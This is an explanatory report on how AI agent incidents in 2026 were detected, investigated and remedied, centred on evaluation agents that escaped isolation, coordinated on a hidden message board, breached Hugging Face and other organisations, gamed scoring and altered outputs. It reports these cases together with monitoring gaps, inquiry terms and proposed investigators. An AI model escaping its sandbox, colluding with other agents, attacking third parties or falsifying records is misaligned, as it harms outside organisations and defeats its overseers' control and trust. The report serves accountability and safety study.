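| 4 to 6 July | The package service failed, and responders found that agents had controlled it | They took it offline, fixed the known flaw and rebuilt it |
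| 7 July | The rebuilt service was running | Cyber evaluations resumed |
| 11 to 13 July | OpenAI reports no alert of its own | Agents breached Hugging Face |
| 16 and 17 July | Hugging Face announced a breach | OpenAI asked whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual use of credentials | Responders began stopping the runs |
| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, and the two companies made the link |

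The message board began during training on 12 May, when an agent needed a file it couldn't reach and left a note in the package service asking other agents for it. More agents found such notes and added their own. On 26 May, some of these agents reached the internet through the same service.

A trigger based on harm would not have applied in May, because nobody outside had complained and no harm was apparent. A trigger based on broken limits would have applied, because OpenAI meant to keep these agents offline and apart from one another. A reviewer could have learned that both limits had failed and that agents tried to get around them when a task was otherwise impossible. A wider search of that day's logs might also have shown that agents in another experiment were using strangers' exposed credentials to write to Hugging Face. OpenAI has no evidence connecting this activity to the July breach.

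The reviewer could not have predicted the July attack, but could have changed what the model behind most of it learned. Training of that model, which was new and highly persistent, began on 11 June, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk by OpenAI. The message board and the internet route were available during the training. If OpenAI had closed both in May, rather than making repairs in July, the model would have had fewer chances to learn that such shortcuts work.

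The alert on 27 June came a day after agents gained administrator rights over the package service. Responders found that agents were using the service to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. They advised letting the run continue, which may have seemed reasonable because a hacking test is bound to produce traffic that looks like hacking. OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts its tests set off, so it's hard to tell how unusual this one looked.

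But the responders had only explained where the traffic came from, and still needed to ask whether the test allowed it. If near misses were scored by their realistic worst case, agents moving around a company's internal network would have qualified for a review. The reviewer could then have checked the list of administrators and found two accounts that agents had created the evening before.

The outage on 4 July was a much clearer trigger. It would have met Google's criteria for downtime and for action by on-call engineers, and responders soon confirmed that agents had taken over the service. The responders sensibly preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and reported the flaw to the supplier. But the leaders in charge did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered, even though on-call staff had identified it eight days earlier.

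OpenAI therefore fixed a security flaw and restarted the tests two days after opening the incident. This resembles Knight Capital's narrow response to its 2011 loss. A reviewer with access to the preserved storage could probably have read the agents' messages and seen that they were pooling their work. OpenAI could then have kept the tests off until it had separated the agents properly. That might not have prevented the agents' next escape, because it relied on a different flaw that nobody at OpenAI knew about. The rebuilt service blocked three attempts to reach outside addresses on 6 July, but another attempt succeeded early on 8 July.

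Within three days, agents had set up a new message board, regained internet access and found exposed credentials for Hugging Face accounts. From 11 to 13 July, they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied four private code repositories. OpenAI already had software that monitored models' chains of thought for signs of misbehaviour, but it wasn't running on these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) claims that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That may be right, but OpenAI improved its monitoring for this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, so the claim has the same weakness as Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash. OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate.

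When Hugging Face announced on 16 July that AI agents had attacked it, OpenAI contacted it as a worried customer. Less than two weeks earlier, OpenAI had found its own agents in control of an internal service. The announcement should have triggered a search of recent transcripts for Hugging Face's name, which would have taken little effort. The breach of Hugging Face was already over, but the search could have stopped the agents before they moved deeper into OpenAI's systems on 19 July.

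That day's alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents gained administrator access to a research cluster and reached stored passwords and keys. The delay is a good reason to let on-call staff stop a test before investigating.

OpenAI and Hugging Face had each held part of the evidence for days before the link to Hugging Face emerged, partly by luck. On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored on an outside platform, and asked the company to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of its own breach, and had found the address of OpenAI's package service during its investigation.

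On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report and a shorter post. It wrote in the report that the early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in the post that they "should have". The post also names weak escalation as a contributing factor. Neither account explains why the observation in May went no further, or what the on-call staff considered when they gave their advice in June. OpenAI says it is still reviewing its procedures, which the outside inquiry by METR and Redwood Research did not cover.

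### Other disclosures in 2026

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests, as Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the first day of the search, reviewed 141,006 runs, and found three incidents in which Claude models had accessed real organisations' systems. The incidents involved six runs, four of which affected the same organisation, according to the passage Willison (2026) quotes.

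The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident the same week. In 10 of 122 runs of a hacking exercise, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. The attempts failed and AISI knows of no real harm, according to its technical paper (quoted in Willison, 2026).

| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic | AISI |
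|---|---|---|---|
| First unauthorised activity against the outside targets | 11 July, for the main breach | April | 25 July |
| Discovery | 20 July | 24 July | 28 July |
| How staff found it | An alert, then a call to the victim | A search of old transcripts | An alert about data leaving the system |
| Had the targets noticed? | Yes | No, in the two cases where Anthropic could reach them | Not known |

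AISI was by far the quickest to contain the activity. It did so within about an hour of discovering it, although the agents had been active for up to three days by then.

Anthropic's incidents would probably have stayed hidden without the news from OpenAI. The two organisations Anthropic reached had noticed nothing, so complaints would not have exposed the incidents. Random sampling would probably have missed them too, because only six of the 141,006 runs were bad, and a sample of 1,000 has about a 4% chance of including one. A serious incident at a competitor is therefore a useful trigger for an investigation in its own right, at least for companies that run the same kind of test, because staff then know roughly what to look for and can search every record.

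The bad runs made up 8% of AISI's total and 0.004% of Anthropic's, but these rates are not a fair comparison of how dangerous the agents were. AISI's figure comes from a single evaluation with internet access, while Anthropic's covers a huge number of runs in which Claude could have obtained access. The tests may also have differed in many other ways.

In Anthropic's case, the internet connection resulted from a configuration error that followed a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner (Valverde, 2026, *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*). AISI had provided access on purpose. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that AISI also lists disabled safeguards as a possible factor, along with the lack of explicit instructions about what the agents must not do online. If nobody told an agent to leave real websites alone, a reviewer can say that it did something its operators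 never intended, but not that it disobeyed an instruction.

The disclosures from Meta and Google are less detailed. In March 2026 *The Information*, a technology news site, reported that an AI agent at Meta had answered a question on an internal forum without permission from the engineer who was using it. An employee followed the agent's advice and accidentally exposed company and user data for about two hours to staff who weren't authorised to see it. Meta gave the event its second-highest severity rating. The agent had only posted a message, so a trigger based on agents' actions could easily have missed the incident.

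Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an outside assessment of how AI companies use agents internally. Participants shared two incidents anonymously, so the public can't tell whether either happened at Google.

After the Hugging Face case, OpenAI reported another in September 2026. It had learned in August that its agents had accessed a portal for Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over.

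### Findings about the models

The Hugging Face reviews contain the most evidence about why the agents behaved as they did. Impossible tasks were a major factor. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer they worked, but longer runs gave them more time to find it, so this doesn't prove that frustration, or anything like it, led them to join.

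The agents also cheated in ways that went beyond looking up answers, so keeping the answers off the internet would not have stopped them. Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the code that served as proof of success. They wrongly believed that the test's scoring software would also check how they had obtained the code. The attack on Hugging Face seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version never checked how the code was obtained, so breaking into another company did not improve the agents' scores.

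Many agents recognised that they were exceeding their task. One wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure, then went ahead after another agent posted a "GO" message with a six-minute deadline. Others called the activity unethical and refused to join. But Wijk and colleagues found that, of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly took part. Reviewers who read only a few transcripts could have found agents that refused or agents that joined, and drawn the wrong conclusion.

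Paganini (2026) notes in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* that Anthropic's three incidents involved three different models, each of which behaved differently once there was evidence that the targets were real. This suggests that the choice of model affects how far a configuration error goes, though three incidents with different targets are too few to rank the models.

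The two reports on Hugging Face appear to conflict about falsified records. OpenAI writes that no attempt it observed had affected the logs that its scoring software and monitors read. But Wijk and colleagues found altered outputs in some of the transcripts that OpenAI had given them. Both could be right if the monitors use separate logs, or if OpenAI was describing different runs. The teams published on the same day, and the outside investigators had not seen OpenAI's report, so neither addressed the conflict. A company that plans to rely on monitoring should resolve the discrepancy.

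### Findings about the organisations

Some of the models' behaviour started with mistakes in their training setup. OpenAI had accidentally included tasks that were impossible because files or necessary tools were missing. One task required an agent to give a social-media post a particular time, but the agent's tools could not set one. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind the attack.

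In preliminary experiments after the breach, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI gave them the instructions and surrounding software that customers normally get. OpenAI had good reason to leave out some safeguards during the original tests, since it wanted to measure the models' maximum capabilities. But it then depended on an isolated environment in which many runs shared one package service and the same credential.

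Nobody connected the alerts, which was another organisational failure. One team saw the message board in May and on-call staff saw it in June, but the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about it. OpenAI says this happened because the agents' behaviour did not fit neatly into its existing categories of safety and security incidents. The security team could treat the outage as a server flaw, and the people who understood training had no reason to get involved. A shared log of every breached limit would have recorded all three observations in one place.

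Keeping these findings separate is useful because they lead to different fixes. If a review concludes only that the model was misaligned, the company will retrain it, and its successor may misbehave in a new way. Connecting alerts and checking tests for impossible tasks would help with the next model too. But if the company only improved its procedures, its agents would still treat other people's systems as acceptable targets, and staff would have to catch them every time.

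### METR's catalogue of 44 incidents

These cases became public because companies chose to disclose them. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is an attempt to collect such cases. By mid-June 2026, before the Hugging Face breach, it listed 44 incidents in which agents acted clearly against the user's intention.

METR (2026) rates each incident on two scales. *Overreach* is how far the agent knowingly went beyond the user's intended scope, for example by escaping an isolated environment. *Deceptiveness* covers the steps it took to avoid detection, such as lying or erasing evidence. Each scale has four levels, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. Claude Opus 4.7, a language model, then ranks the incidents within each level.

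Twenty-five of the incidents involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. METR found none in which an agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from its logs, and concluded that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 if companies had applied it. The falsified transcripts from July make that finding seem less certain. Whether companies apply monitoring also proved important, since OpenAI was not running its monitors on the tests that led to the breach.

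The incidents came from three kinds of source:

| Source | Incidents | How METR chose them |
|---|---|---|
| METR's own tests of companies' models | 18 | The most interesting cases from a quick review of more than 100 cheating solutions |
| Public documents | 24 | An AI agent searched for incidents, and METR kept those with enough detail |
| Companies taking part in METR's assessment | 2 | The companies shared them anonymously |

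The catalogue can't show how often agents misbehave, because nobody knows how many runs the 44 incidents came from. METR also left out most of the cheating it found in its own tests and any test designed to provoke bad behaviour. It warns that companies may have failed to notice or report much more severe incidents.

The catalogue also cannot show which company's agents are worst. Of the 24 public incidents, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, and three came from an OpenAI blog post. None came from Google or Meta. Suppose two companies each have 100 incidents in a million runs, and one publicly describes 20 of them while the other describes two. The first company's agents would appear ten times as bad in a catalogue like this.

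To calculate a rate, investigators need to know the number of runs and search all of them, or a random sample, in the same way. Anthropic's review of 141,006 runs comes closer to meeting these conditions, but the six bad runs it found are a minimum because the search may have missed others. They are also limited evidence about agents doing ordinary work.

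## Who investigates, and on what terms

In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which it had found in test sessions that its first review missed, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. The incident took place in January, three months before the earliest one Anthropic had already reported. Anthropic corrected the mistake itself, but an outsider without its records could not have found the missed incident.

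### Four kinds of investigator

| Investigator | Independence | Access | Speed | Power to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team responsible | Very low, since it examines its own work | Knows the system best and holds most of the records | Hours or days | Whatever managers allow |
| A separate internal team | Moderate, since it has a different manager but the same employer | Usually anything inside the company | Days or weeks | Whatever managers allow |
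| Outsiders the company invites | Depends on who pays and who can end the arrangement | Whatever the company agrees to | Days or months | Often subject to redaction or a veto |
| A public body with legal powers | High, unless politicians interfere | Can compel evidence but may lack expertise | Often more than a year | Usually decides for itself |

The responsible team has to start the investigation, because it can copy evidence before that evidence disappears, but it shouldn't make the final judgment. At the invented shop, the engineer who built the payment tool could find the missing signature check within an hour, but she would then be judging her own decision to leave it out. An internal audit team wouldn't have that conflict, although it would still answer to a chief executive who may have rushed the launch.

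Companies can invite outside investigators on very different terms. Cruise hired and paid the law firm that reviewed its dealings with regulators, while the researchers who examined OpenAI's agents took no fee and had six days.

### How the US safety board uses company staff

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has about 400 employees, too few to include an expert on every engine and flight computer, so it borrows experts from the companies it is investigating. Under its *party system*, organisations whose staff or products played a part in an accident, such as the airline, the manufacturer and the pilots' union, can supply technical specialists. The Federal Aviation Administration takes part by law. The NTSB doesn't admit lawyers, insurers or people who represent claimants.

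The specialists join working groups on subjects such as the engines or the maintenance records, each led by an NTSB investigator. The specialists help examine the evidence and can correct a misunderstanding about how a part works before it enters the record. NTSB staff write the analysis without them, and the board's members vote on the probable cause. The parties can propose findings, but the board doesn't have to accept them.

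Parties must also leave it to the NTSB to release information about the investigation. In 2018 the NTSB removed Tesla from an investigation into a fatal crash after the company published details of it. In 2024 it cut off Boeing's access to investigative information after an executive talked to reporters about a panel that had blown out of an Alaska Airlines jet.

The system creates a conflict of interest, because a manufacturer's engineers know which facts could help someone sue their employer. The research institute RAND warned about this in its 2000 review of the NTSB. Victims' families have no comparable place in the working groups. The board can limit the damage because it chairs every group and can subpoena evidence that a party holds back.

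If the NTSB's rules had applied to the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's engineers could have explained their logs and package service, and Hugging Face's engineers, working in the same group, could have challenged those explanations. OpenAI would not have chosen which dates to investigate or redacted the report.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States tried a weaker version of this for computer security. President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2021, and it began work in 2022. Its members were part-time, drawn from government and industry, and it had no power to compel evidence.

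The board still produced a tough report in 2024 on how hackers linked to China had read US officials' email through Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft cooperated, and the board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and the company's security culture was inadequate. The inquiry also led Microsoft to correct a public error. The company had published a likely root cause in September 2023 and told the board that November that this account was inaccurate, but it didn't correct the public version until the following March, after the board had asked about it repeatedly.

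In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the board's members, along with those of the Department of Homeland Security's other advisory committees. The board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into American telecoms companies, at the time. An executive order had created the board, so the administration could remove its members without asking Congress. An investigator of AI incidents would need a firmer legal basis, especially if it might criticise companies with influence in Washington.

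### The terms of the OpenAI inquiry

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI argue in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* that no US agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the Hugging Face breach. As far as they know, everyone who examined it had OpenAI's consent.

Two of the three outside investigators, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, worked for METR. The third, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, was under contract to METR. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July 2026 and planned to spend two days at its offices. After they raised questions about the data and noted gaps in it, OpenAI invited them back for two days in early August and two more in mid-August.

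OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, although nearly all the data came from 7 July onwards. The agreement listed seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and were they in use or only under test?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
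6. Did they collaborate, and how?
7. Did the test itself contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the seventh question. METR took no payment, in line with its usual policy, but accepted free computing credits to analyze the transcripts.

The investigators spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems. They also couldn't run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers had no access either. These restrictions were understandable, since the model had just broken into another company, but they prevented the investigators from rerunning the failure with one condition changed.

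OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one, citing its intellectual property. The investigators paraphrased some of the others. They also changed some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. In return, they could say publicly that OpenAI had removed something important if the two sides failed to agree on how to describe it.

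Wijk and colleagues explain that the agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the intrusion, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and repairs. It also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, so the investigators could not test an obvious lead. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that training had taught the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which could explain why they followed requests on an unauthorised message board.

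### Whether the inquiry was too narrow

Buck Shlegeris, chief executive of Redwood, which took part in the inquiry, is among the critics. He says in The Indian Express that it covered only a small part of what happened, and arguably not the most important part. He thinks investigating the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure would reveal more about how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI is fixing the problem. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues that if outsiders can get access to nuclear and aircraft systems despite those industries' commercial secrets, they can get access to AI systems too.

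Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened his own investigation in September. Common Dreams' *Hawley Probe Into AI Breakout Called an Important Step* quotes his letter to OpenAI, in which he complained that the public knew only what the company had disclosed and what it had "allowed your partner auditors to investigate".

The short visits affected what the investigators could learn. Cotra says their view of the incident changed substantially over the six days. Until the third visit, they thought "PHASEONE", a term in the agents' messages, referred to a phase of a joint project. It was actually an agent's name, and usually referred to the agent that coordinated much of the attempt to cheat. If OpenAI had held them to the two days originally planned, they would probably have got this wrong in their report.

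OpenAI did extend the inquiry twice and shared the agents' full reasoning. Wijk and colleagues consider it very valuable to involve independent researchers early, as OpenAI did while its own investigation was still under way, and they say the exercise "sets an excellent precedent". No agency was ready to step in, so if the investigators had refused the terms, the public would probably have had only OpenAI's account. That was a good reason to accept the invitation, but it doesn't justify the narrow terms, which other companies could now copy and call the result independent.

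The investigators also admit that they had an incentive to go easy on OpenAI. METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies. In a footnote, the investigators say they knew their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions. The admission is to their credit, but readers can't tell which passages would otherwise have been harsher. An investigator with a legal right of entry would depend much less on developers' invitations.

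### What METR thinks an investigation should establish

METR published a more ambitious plan the day before it reached the agreement with OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them closely.

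Investigators would establish which models were involved, what safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether they deceived people or colluded. They would test whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause in training, for example by checking whether any training runs had rewarded similar behaviour, and assess whether the developer's planned remedy would address that cause.

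| Access METR proposed | What it got at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run all the models involved and reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | Out of scope |
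| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days |

METR would also like *ablation tests*, in which researchers retrain a model without some of its data to see whether the behaviour goes away. These would give much stronger evidence of a cause than a transcript can, but retraining a large model could be very expensive.

The proposal acknowledges that a narrower first inquiry could give the public basic facts sooner. Similarly, the NTSB usually publishes a preliminary report within weeks and its analysis much later. The OpenAI inquiry would be easier to defend as a preliminary report if a full investigation followed.

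### METR's inquiry at Anthropic

Anthropic agreed to an independent METR investigation of its four incidents in September 2026, on terms that appear more generous. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and both sides can agree to extend it. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it.

The fourth incident shows why this access could be useful. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* describes how an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its hacking exercise impossible. It tried to leave the task eight times but couldn't, then broke into a stranger's computer. It considered in only 1% of its reasoning blocks that the computer might belong to an unrelated third party. Anthropic is less concerned about this incident than about the other three,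 partly because the model tried to stop. That may be reasonable, but an outsider should check it because Anthropic is judging its own model.

Eight weeks from the announcement would have fallen in early November. METR's *Updates* page lists no report on the incidents up to 5 November, but it also omits the August report on OpenAI, so a missing entry isn't good evidence that METR hasn't published one. METR released findings on 5 November about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this work is separate from the incident inquiry.

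METR's right to publish varies by contract. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) says that Anthropic had the right to veto this review of part of its August risk report but removed nothing. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material. Every agreement with an outside investigator should include at least the right to make those disclosures.

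### Proposals for public investigators

METR also took its concerns to Congress, where its president, Chris Painter, testified to Hawley's subcommittee on 30 September. He stressed that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have done (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). He also asked companies and the government to publish more about incidents, models' capabilities and how well safeguards work, according to Krishnan (2026) in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*. Hawley was more interested in making developers pay for the harm their products cause, and the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

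Several bills would change who reports or investigates AI incidents, but none of those described below had become law by late November 2026. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days and let the department order a slowdown or shutdown. It would apply to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year.

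The bill's sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, but it might not have covered that breach. *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company doesn't offer to others. The testing exclusion might have applied because the agents were taking a test, even though GPT-5.6 Sol was publicly available.

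As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a broader oversight bill, would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for incident reporting and outside audits. In November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, circulated a summary of a version that would let stronger state laws stand, but that version's text had not appeared by 26 November.

The ROOT CAUSE Act, which two House members introduced on 18 November, comes closest to creating an NTSB for AI. It would set up a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* reports that the board would identify root causes and recommend changes, but could not regulate companies or assign liability. According to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*, the board would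 publish its criteria for choosing incidents and need a majority vote to open an investigation.

Published criteria would make it harder to ignore an embarrassing case, but the vote means that a case could meet them and still not be investigated. The board would also need power to compel evidence, which neither article mentions. Arnold and Llerena want a federal investigator to have that power, along with its own experts and the right to bring in groups such as METR. To protect companies, they would limit each investigation to the incident that triggered it and legally protect some confidential information.

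Some other countries already have investigators with part of this role. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for inspectors to investigate incidents involving self-driving vehicles without assigning blame. The Dutch Safety Board, which investigates many kinds of accidents, published a report in 2021 on security flaws in Citrix software, so a general safety board can investigate a software failure. In 2024 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, proposed that the UK government build its own capacity to monitor and investigate AI incidents.

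### Candour and accountability

A public investigator still has to persuade people to talk. An engineer who dismissed an alert can best explain why it seemed harmless, but her explanation could help someone sue her employer. If the law keeps everything she says secret, however, the people harmed may be unable to prove their case.

Companies often deal with this risk by putting lawyers in charge. American law generally protects confidential communications with a lawyer for legal advice, and many documents prepared for a lawsuit, so a company may have its lawyers hire the technical investigators. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods found in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023) that lawyers sometimes discourage investigators from writing a full report or recommending improvements. The company may learn less from its own investigation as a result.

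This protection can also fail. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to give a consultant's report on a data breach to customers who were suing the bank, because the bank would have commissioned a similar report even without the lawsuit. Since a company can't rely on privilege to keep an ordinary post-mortem secret, it may as well make the report useful.

In aviation, pilots and other staff can report their own mistakes to a system run by NASA, which removes their names. If they report an unintentional violation within ten days, they can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. A similar system for AI could collect near misses from staff at many companies, but it shouldn't shield a manager who knowingly launched a dangerous agent.

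In a US lawsuit for damages after an accident, courts can't admit the NTSB's report on the probable cause, but they can admit its investigators' factual reports. A victim's family can use those facts and hire its own expert to argue about the cause. AI incidents could work the same way. Courts could use logs and transcripts, but not the investigator's conclusions, to decide who pays.

Trade secrets are a better reason to limit what investigators publish than to deny them access. The NTSB can examine confidential designs, and the law lets it disclose trade secrets when safety requires, after notifying the companies concerned. Someone investigating an AI system could often explain a cause without revealing much of value to a competitor. For example, OpenAI disclosed that training had rewarded an agent for taking control of a machine to change its clock. This shows other developers what to check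 for without showing them how to build a better model.

Even the possibility of a criminal investigation gives employees a reason to say as little as they can. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer and the founder of the security company ImmuniWeb, told SC Media that prosecutors must investigate once a victim of an AI agent's hacking files a criminal complaint. His claim is too strong for the United States, where prosecutors have wide discretion.

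None of these rules helps people who don't know that an AI system has harmed them. Two of the organisations that Claude broke into had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them. Any law that protects what staff tell investigators should therefore also require the company to tell victims promptly what its system did to them.

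## Whether reviews lead to change

Even when an investigator finds the cause of an incident, other people have to carry out the recommendations to prevent another. At the invented shop, the main finding is that the payment tool never checks for a signature. "The payment tool must refuse any refund for a parcel with a recorded signature" is a much better recommendation than "Improve refund controls", because nobody could tell whether the shop had followed the vaguer one. The shop should assign the task to one named engineer and set a date, because a task that belongs to a whole department is easy for everyone to postpone.

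When she reports that the check is ready, a colleague should submit the 80 wrong refunds to a copy of the tool and confirm that it refuses them. This tests only old cases, so before switching the agent back on, the shop should also decide what result would make it switch the agent off again. Without the check, the agent paid about 35 wrong refunds a week. If the check catches 95% of them, one or two a week will remain. For the first week, the bookkeeper could compare every refund with the delivery records, and the shop could switch the agent off if she finds six or more wrong ones. If the check does catch 95%, that many would occur by chance in fewer than 1% of weeks.

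A fix can also fail to reach the people who need it. In February 2026, developers fixed a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data-compression tool, before anyone knew it was a security risk, but they didn't release a new version at the time. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), attackers could have used the flaw to run their own code on affected systems. OpenAI found the flaw months later while testing its own defences.

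### Strong and weak remedies

RCA2, the hospital guideline with the scoring matrix for choosing cases, also ranks remedies by strength. Its *action hierarchy*, which comes from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), generally ranks a remedy higher the less it depends on people remembering to do the right thing. Retraining staff, issuing a new policy and adding a warning label are weak because a tired nurse can forget or overlook them. Checklists, extra staff and software alerts are in the middle. Connectors that fit only the correct tube are among the strongest. Under the guideline, every review should include at least one strong or intermediate action, and a way to measure whether each action worked.

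Nobody seems to have tested a version for AI agents, but a reasonable translation might look like this:

| Strength | In a hospital | For an AI agent | At the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | Retraining, reminders, a new policy | A changed prompt, or a monitor that only sends alerts | Rewrite the sentence about signatures |
| Intermediate | Checklists, extra staff, independent calculations | A retrained model, or a monitor that pauses the agent until a person responds | Have a second model look up each delivery record |
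| Stronger | Equipment that makes the error impossible, or removal of the hazard | A withdrawn permission or a withdrawn product | Make the payment tool refuse, or stop using the agent for refunds |

Retraining a model is the hardest fix to classify as strong or weak. Training hospital staff is a weak fix partly because people forget it and new staff never had it. A retrained model keeps what it learned, and every copy changes at once. But developers can't guarantee how it will behave in situations they haven't tested, and retraining may introduce new faults.

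The guideline also rates checking a dose as a weak action if one nurse calculates it and another looks over the result, but as an intermediate action if both calculate it independently. Similarly, a second AI model will probably accept a plausible mistake if it reads only the refund agent's explanation, but has a better chance of catching the mistake if it looks up the delivery record itself.

A changed prompt can still have a large effect, as OpenAI found when it tested agents with its production instructions and software. But if about 700 agents were attacking, even a hundredfold reduction would leave about seven, and one could be enough if it can break in without the others. Changing the prompt is worthwhile because it takes little time or money, but the shop still needs the signature check.

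The ranking rests mostly on engineering judgement, although some results support it. The VA had staff inspect its psychiatric wards with a checklist and remove fixtures that patients could use to take their own lives. *Sustained Effectiveness of the Mental Health Environment of Care Checklist* (Watts et al., 2017) found that suicides on these wards fell from 4.2 to 0.74 per 100,000 admissions. This before-and-after comparison can't rule out that other improvements in care contributed, but the reduction was large and lasted for years.

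### Evidence on whether reviews work

The best evidence for reviews comes from experiments on debriefs, in which people discuss their performance after a task. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013), in *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?*, pooled 46 samples with 2,136 participants. Debriefs improved performance by an average of 0.67 standard deviations compared with a control condition. If scores follow a bell curve, the average debriefed participant did better than about 75% of those in the control condition. Keiser and Arthur (2021) pooled 61 studies and found a somewhat larger effect, 0.79.

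These studies are good evidence that people learn from debriefs, but they mostly measured task performance rather than whether a rare accident happened again. A debrief also won't change how an AI agent behaves unless its operators then change the agent or something around it.

Hospital reviews look less effective. *Our Current Approach to Root Cause Analysis* (Kellogg and colleagues, 2017) examined 302 root cause analyses from eight years at one large American academic institution. Only 106 proposed any solutions. The most common types among their 731 solutions were training (20%), process changes (19.6%) and reinforcing existing policy (15.2%). Several types of event kept happening despite repeated reviews. Hibbert and colleagues (2018) found a similar pattern in 227 reviews from Victoria, Australia, rating 8% of the 1,137 recommendations as strong and 48% as weak.

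Neither study had a comparison group of hospitals without reviews, so the events might have been even more common if no reviews had been held. Counting recommendations also doesn't show whether staff carried them out. The studies are better evidence of what reviewers recommend, which is often the cheapest remedy.

The NTSB tracks what happens to its recommendations for much longer. It has issued more than 15,000 since 1967 and reports that recipients have acted acceptably on roughly four in five. It can't order anyone to comply, but it grades the responses and publishes the grades. The law also requires the Department of Transportation to reply within 90 days.

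An acceptance rate doesn't show how long a change took. After two trains collided in Connecticut in 1969, the board began recommending systems that stop a train automatically. Congress didn't require them on many lines until 2008, after a collision near Los Angeles killed 25 people, and railways finished installing them in 2020. The rate also doesn't show whether recommendations prevented accidents, since a company may readily accept a recommendation to do what it had already planned.

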